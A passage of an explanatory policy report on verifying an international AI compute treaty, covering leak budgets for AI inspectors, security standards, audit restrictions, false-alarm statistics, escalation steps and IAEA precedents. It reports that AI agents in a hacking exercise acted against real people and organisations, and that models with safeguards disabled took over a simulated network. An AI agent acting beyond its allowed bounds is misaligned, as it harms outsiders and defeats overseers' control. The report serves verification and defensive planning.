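At that rate, an idea of 300 bytes would take about 67 years to leak. A 32-byte key would take seven years, so B should change its keys more often than every seven years. The rate is higher than the five bits a year that would follow from Cankaya's count of one bit for each deliberate fault, because the date of a fault also carries information.

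AI inspectors could use up such a budget quickly. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya cites, a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,200 well-chosen questions could extract a 300-byte idea. B would want to cap the number of questions and see them in advance. The Agency would object to showing them in advance, because a prover that knows the test can prepare for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could restrict the tests, for instance by letting them run a model but not read individual weights.

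Physical leaks could make this bookkeeping pointless. A radio signal carrying one bit per second would leak about four megabytes in a year, many thousands of times more than the verdicts could leak in the worst case. B has some protection, because only someone close enough to receive the signal could use it, and B controls the surrounding building. B can also switch the room off between checks, and keep or destroy the machines when the Agency has finished with them.

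### Security standards and AI attackers

All of this assumes that nobody breaks in, and standards for how developers should protect frontier models are still taking shape. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute hopes to work out better practices with developers, and these could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to make the practices compulsory.

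Security specialists can aim for a level on the five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. The highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. Cankaya's design assumes attackers of this class, and he mentions an SL5 task force among the groups working on the problem. Developers normally try to keep outsiders away from their models, but under a treaty B would have to protect its secrets from people and machines it had agreed to let in. Cankaya requires the verification equipment to be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors, and to be secure against both B and the Agency.

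AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. The network had stronger defences than earlier ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

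The conditions favoured the attacker because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category. Even so, OpenAI said before the model's release that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, which by its definition includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

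The test used a simulated company network, so it does not show that these models could reach an isolated evaluation room. But the Agency's own offices would have email, personnel files and travel bookings on a similar network, so it should keep as little there as possible. A thief would learn almost nothing from B's hashes, but floor plans, photographs and the chip register would help an attacker, and interview notes could expose an informant. The Agency could store the sensitive records on computers with no outside connection, require two officials from different states to unlock them, and delete them on an agreed date.

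The Agency would also have to control its own AI tools. On 28 July 2026, staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had run a hacking exercise with internet access 122 times, and in ten of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations (AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*). Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute then paused its riskiest tests, and by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

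If the Agency only had to protect B's weights, it could tolerate an hour's delay in stopping a leak, because even at one megabit per second, less than a two-thousandth of the terabyte would get out. But at one kilobit per second, an hour is enough to leak 450 kilobytes, or 1,500 short ideas. Live monitoring therefore cannot replace isolation, and an AI inspector that reads B's code should have no outside connection.

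### Restrictions that would make an audit inconclusive

B can keep many things to itself without weakening an audit, such as its customers' names, the purpose of a model or the contents of a screen. Other restrictions would prevent the Agency from reaching a conclusion:

| Restriction | Consequence for the Agency |
|---|---|
| B withholds the keys to encrypted traffic | It can confirm that the records are unchanged, but not what they contain |
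| B withholds software versions or batch sizes | It can't tell a false record from a rounding difference |
| B chooses which records or racks to open | A clean sample rules out nothing about the rest |
| B allows no second attempt after the clusters disagree | It has no verdict |
| B rounds its power readings to the nearest 10 megawatts | It could overlook about 3,600 busy H100s |
| B closes a hall with 1,000 H100s | It can't account for up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year |

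The rounding error is small relative to the 140 megawatts that B's 100,000-chip site draws, but it is enough to power 3,600 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation could carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. B may also want to delay a verdict so that its timing doesn't reveal the schedule of B's experiments. A delay of a day or a week would hardly harm the audit. A verdict that comes only after B has trained and copied the model may still be conclusive, but in Daley's terms it provides information rather than a warning.

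The parties can calculate in advance how much of B's computing may stay closed. If the treaty's limit is *C* FLOP and nobody can observe the closed chips for a year, their number *k* must satisfy

*k* < *C* / (*H* × *U* × *L*),

where *H* is again the peak speed of a chip, *U* the utilisation and *L* the length of a year in seconds. For H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, this gives about 7,900 chips for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, 790 for 10²⁵ and 79 for 10²⁴. The number applies to all of B's closed halls together, since B could combine them for one run. A treaty that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore leave B fewer than ten unobserved servers in the whole country.

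B could close more chips to inspectors if the Agency could monitor those chips from outside the hall with a power meter and a tap. If B's armed forces refuse even that for a hall with several thousand chips, the Agency can still report on the rest of the site, but it cannot certify that B has stayed below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

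## Judging suspicious findings

Suppose B withholds nothing and one of the Agency's checks still fails. Inspectors retrain a segment of B's declared run, and the resulting weights differ from B's checkpoint by 6 per cent, although honest repetitions on the same hardware differ by only about 2 per cent. B may have done undeclared training in that segment. But a chip may also have malfunctioned, an engineer may have updated the software without recording it, or someone may have filed the wrong checkpoint.

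*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. If B can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, it has less reason to fear detection, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if A treats every fault as deliberate. The draft proposes that both sides find out in advance what typically causes false alarms, and agree on an investigation that always ends by identifying either an error or malice. It leaves the design of that investigation, among other questions, to its readers.

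### Telling errors from cheating

Each cause tends to leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Likely pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | One isolated mismatch | Repeat the work and check the neighbouring segments |
| Unrecorded software update | Many mismatches from one date onwards | Repeat the work with the new version |
| Wrong file or label | B's file matches a hash from another job | Look for the file that matches the right hash |
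| Undeclared work | No innocent explanation reproduces B's result | Compare power readings, tap records and staff accounts |

B handed over its hashes before it knew which segments the Agency would choose, so it can't write a new file to fit its excuse. If B blames a software update, the version it names has to reproduce the recorded result.

Random faults are the hardest excuse to test because nobody can reproduce them, but they are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one with rates of up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other with rates of up to about 30. If each chip counts as one device, B's 10,000 chips would average less than one such error in a 90-day run, even at the higher rate. B could plausibly blame one mismatch on a cosmic ray, but not ten. A chip with a manufacturing defect may fail repeatedly, but inspectors can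 test that chip.

### Why most flags may be false

Suppose the Agency carries out 1,000 audits, and 1 per cent of them involve a breach. Suppose also that its checks flag 90 per cent of the breaches and mistakenly flag 5 per cent of the honest cases.

| | Audits | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 10 | 9 |
| No breach | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

Only about 15 per cent of the flags are real, because honest cases so greatly outnumber breaches.

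A second check on the flagged cases makes the findings much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 8.1 breaches and 2.5 honest cases will fail both, so 77 per cent of the cases flagged twice are breaches. However, about two breaches in ten now go undetected instead of one. When a case fails the first check but passes the second, the chance that it is a breach falls to about 2 per cent.

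The improvement mostly disappears if both checks share a cause of error. Suppose half of the false alarms come from unrecorded software updates. If inspectors rerun those cases with the same outdated software, they will all fail again. About 26 honest cases would then fail both checks, and only 24 per cent of double flags would be real. A power meter would be a better second check, because the software used in a rerun does not affect what the meter recorded months earlier.

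Governments will also disagree about how common breaches are. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 18, the ratio of the 90 per cent detection rate to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If A believed beforehand that one in ten of B's runs was forbidden, a single flag raises its estimate to 67 per cent. If an ally of B believed that only one in 1,000 was forbidden, the same flag raises its estimate to about 2 per cent. After two flags, their estimates are 97 and 24 per cent. Both governments have calculated correctly, so the treaty has to specify how much evidence is enough for each response.

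The error rates in this example are assumptions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for further testing of verification methods, some of which are more mature than others. Joint trials with planted breaches and faults would be the obvious way to measure both rates.

### An escalation procedure

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a shutdown of B's computing clusters. Scher and colleagues set some deadlines in their draft treaty. B would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 24-hour limit for admitting inspectors also comes from the draft. The other times in this table are illustrative:

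| Step | What happens | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | B explains the mismatch | The Agency's staff or any party | 5 days |
| More records | B opens further hashes and repeats the work | Head of the Agency | 3 days |
| Focused visit | Inspectors examine the hall, chips and staff | Executive Council | 2 days to decide, 1 for access, 5 on site |
| More intrusive monitoring | Tests release more detail, and people may read code | Executive Council, with B's cooperation | 14 days |
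| Temporary halt | B switches off the cluster | Head of the Agency; the Council can extend it | Immediate, for up to 7 days |
| Referral | The Council reports B to governments or the UN | Executive Council | 7 days |

Most cases should end with the first or second step. Baker and colleagues mention that arms-control studies have found permanent consultative commissions useful for clearing up misunderstandings. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The channel is perhaps the closest existing equivalent to the clarification step, though it is meant to handle incidents rather than check compliance.

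A focused visit takes B's time and money, which gives B a reason to keep its records in order. The IAEA similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a facility's whole inventory again. More intrusive monitoring puts secrets at risk, because a test that normally gives a yes or no might release several kilobytes, enough to leak an algorithm. Baker and colleagues would therefore begin with the employees of B who know the work best, and let the Agency's staff read code only as a last resort.

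The Council is the weak point of the procedure. The draft's articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the Council's decisions, and because the Council decides by consensus, B could block a visit if it had a seat. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a large majority can stop an inspection, and adopting that rule would prevent B from blocking a visit alone.

### Can the procedure finish in time?

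Without the halt, the steps in the table take up to 37 days. If the Agency raises a flag on day 30 of B's 90-day run, it could reach a referral by day 67. If it raises the flag on day 60, the referral could come as late as day 97, a week after the run ends.

Many forbidden runs would be shorter. At 40 per cent utilisation, B's 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days, before B's first answer was due. A site with 200,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. The Agency could save time by requesting records and preparing a visit while it waits for B's explanation. It could also check more often, but Baker and colleagues point out that saving a few hours on detection has little value if clarification and political decisions take days.

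Copying a finished model is faster still. A trillion weights take up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. The draft allows 24 hours before inspectors enter, which is more than 100 times as long. During that time, officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but B could send the weights out by cable unless a tap or a bandwidth limit prevented it.

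The Agency therefore needs to be able to order a halt at any stage, and a halt should cover large outgoing transfers as well as computation. In MIRI's draft, the technical body may pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. A similar power for suspected breaches would be valuable, but mistaken halts would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues assume, halting 10,000 chips for a week costs about $3.4 million. Acting on single flags would lead to more than five mistaken halts for every justified one, while waiting for a second independent flag would reduce this to about one mistaken halt for every three justified ones. The Agency could normally require two flags, but act on one when the run might finish before the second check.

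### Provider, customer or government?

Even when the Agency is sure that a forbidden run took place, it may not know who was responsible. Suppose a company in state C rents 5,000 chips from an American cloud provider, which operates them in a data centre in state B. The Agency can use tap records to tie the run to the chips, and account and payment records to tie it to the customer. But these records don't show whether the provider or B's government knew about the run.

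*A system overview* assumes in its threat model that a government and all its companies may be working together. That is sensible for designing a detection system, but penalties based on the same assumption would punish B for a foreign customer's deception. Scher and colleagues consider a similar case involving banned research, in which a company in one country hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for preventing the part that happens on its territory. The same rule would let the Agency question C, the United States and B at the same time in this case, though each might blame the others.

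Evidence of tampering can narrow the list of suspects. A customer who only has remote access can't rewire a tap, so a bypassed tap points to someone who could enter the building. Such work also takes rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

Each party's conduct after the discovery is further evidence. The provider should preserve its records, identify the customer and cut off access. MIRI's draft requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to stop and report it. A government can credibly claim it was deceived if it does this promptly, but not if it deletes the account records.

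### What a refusal implies

Baker and colleagues note that the Agency could presume a breach if a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That inference is weaker the more often honest states refuse. Suppose guilty states refuse a visit 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 10 per cent. After a first flag, a refusal would raise the probability of a breach from 15 to 59 per cent. If a war or a spying scandal made honest states refuse half the time, a refusal would raise it only to about 23 per cent.

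If the audit terms give a substitute for each acceptable refusal, as those for B's site do, B has little innocent reason to refuse both the visit and the substitute. If B refuses both, the Agency should at least find that it cannot verify B's compliance. This differs from finding that B broke the limit, and A can respond to it without claiming to know what the chips computed.

### Three inspections or seven

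The parties must still decide how much doubt to accept, because measurements cannot settle the question. Negotiators faced this choice in the 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban. Daley explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

The United States kept lowering the number of inspections it wanted. It suggested 20 a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In between, Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, described a reduction from 12–20 to 8–10. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors reportedly proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Khrushchev thought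 inspections unnecessary and regarded more than two or three as spying. He told Kennedy he was offering that many only for the sake of an agreement.

The two sides even disagreed about how many inspections the Americans had proposed. The Soviets believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested two to four, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. They had talked informally without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, and the two sides settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

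If 70 unexplained tremors occurred each year and ten of them were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68 per cent chance. A seismologist could calculate these figures, but could not say whether 37 per cent was enough to protect the United States or whether four more inspections were worth the Soviet secrets they might expose. Daley concludes that three and seven were both political judgments about acceptable uncertainty.

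An AI treaty would involve the same kind of judgment when the parties set a tolerance for mismatches. With a tighter tolerance, the agency would catch more breaches but also accuse more honest states. Engineers can measure both effects, but governments have to decide how to balance them, preferably before the first suspicious case, when nobody knows who would benefit from the choice.

### From finding to enforcement at the IAEA

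At the IAEA, staff reports go through the director general to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board may then make a formal finding, call on the state to correct the problem and report it to the Security Council (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but in practice the Board decides case by case. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases since 1991. A single report settled the cases of Romania, South Korea and Egypt, while those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran went on for more than a decade. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* criticises the Board for treating Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently.

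Iran's case shows how much time can pass between the steps. From June 2020 the Board repeatedly asked Iran to cooperate with an investigation into possible undeclared nuclear activities, but it made no formal finding until 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026)). The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. In the previous Iranian case, the referral came about five months after the September 2005 finding, as MyJoyOnline reported.

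The results of referral also differed. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. In 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 for referral, but Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls such action unlikely.

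Iran's reasons for refusing access are also hard to judge. Its ambassador said that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". But its president said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran was withholding access as leverage in negotiations. The IAEA reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency" and said it could not verify the status of the facilities and the material in them.

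An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by setting the first consequences in advance, such as extra monitoring or loss of access to new chips. The Council in MIRI's draft can also order a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But a consensus rule would let an accused member block action against itself, as permanent members of the Security Council can with their vetoes.

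### Would the threat of detection deter cheating?

Optimists rely on the idea of a covert adversary, a state that wants to cheat while looking innocent. According to *A system overview*, several imperfect checks may be enough to deter such a state because it must stay hidden every time, whereas an open attacker can keep trying until something works. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also argues that on-site inspectors would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide.

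Sceptics reply that detection deters only if punishment follows. Suppose the Agency flags 90 per cent of breaches and can rule out an innocent explanation in half of those cases, and the Council acts on half of the cases where it can. The chance that a breach is punished is then about 23 per cent. To deter B, the penalty would have to be 4.4 times B's gain from cheating, compared with 1.1 times if every detected breach were punished.

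States would still have an incentive to comply even if the Agency punished every flag, because a cheater would face a 90 per cent risk of punishment and an honest state a 5 per cent risk. But honest states would not tolerate this for long. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. With a 5 per cent error rate, an honest state that had 20 inspections would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false accusation each year. If the Agency required a second independent flag, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent, while the chance of catching a given breach would fall only from 90 to 81 per cent. Requiring a second flag would address much of the objection about false alarms, but not the doubt about whether the Council would act.

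Baker and colleagues also suggest that when a case remains ambiguous, governments could impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability. This would prevent B from building up a large breach through many small incidents, each with a plausible excuse.

The prospect of a decisive lead is a harder problem. If B expects one training run to give it a lasting advantage over every rival, few later penalties would outweigh the gain. Daley accepts that a leader with such expectations would have no incentive to join a monitoring agreement. He thinks an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and stresses that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

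Scher and colleagues try to solve this by removing B's expected gain. Their draft would allow states to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, as a last resort, to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. B would then have less reason to start the run, because it could not expect to finish it. The threat works only if A learns of the run in time, and it makes false alarms far more dangerous. States could act on their own "credible evidence", and the Council would review the action afterwards. At the error rates above, if states attacked after a single flag, about five in six attacks would hit a data centre that had broken no rule.

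Force can also destroy the evidence. Since the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA has not been able to verify what happened to Iran's stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which it estimates at 440.9 kilograms (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). After an attack on B's data centre, the Agency might have no chips left to examine and no way to tell whether B had already copied the weights.
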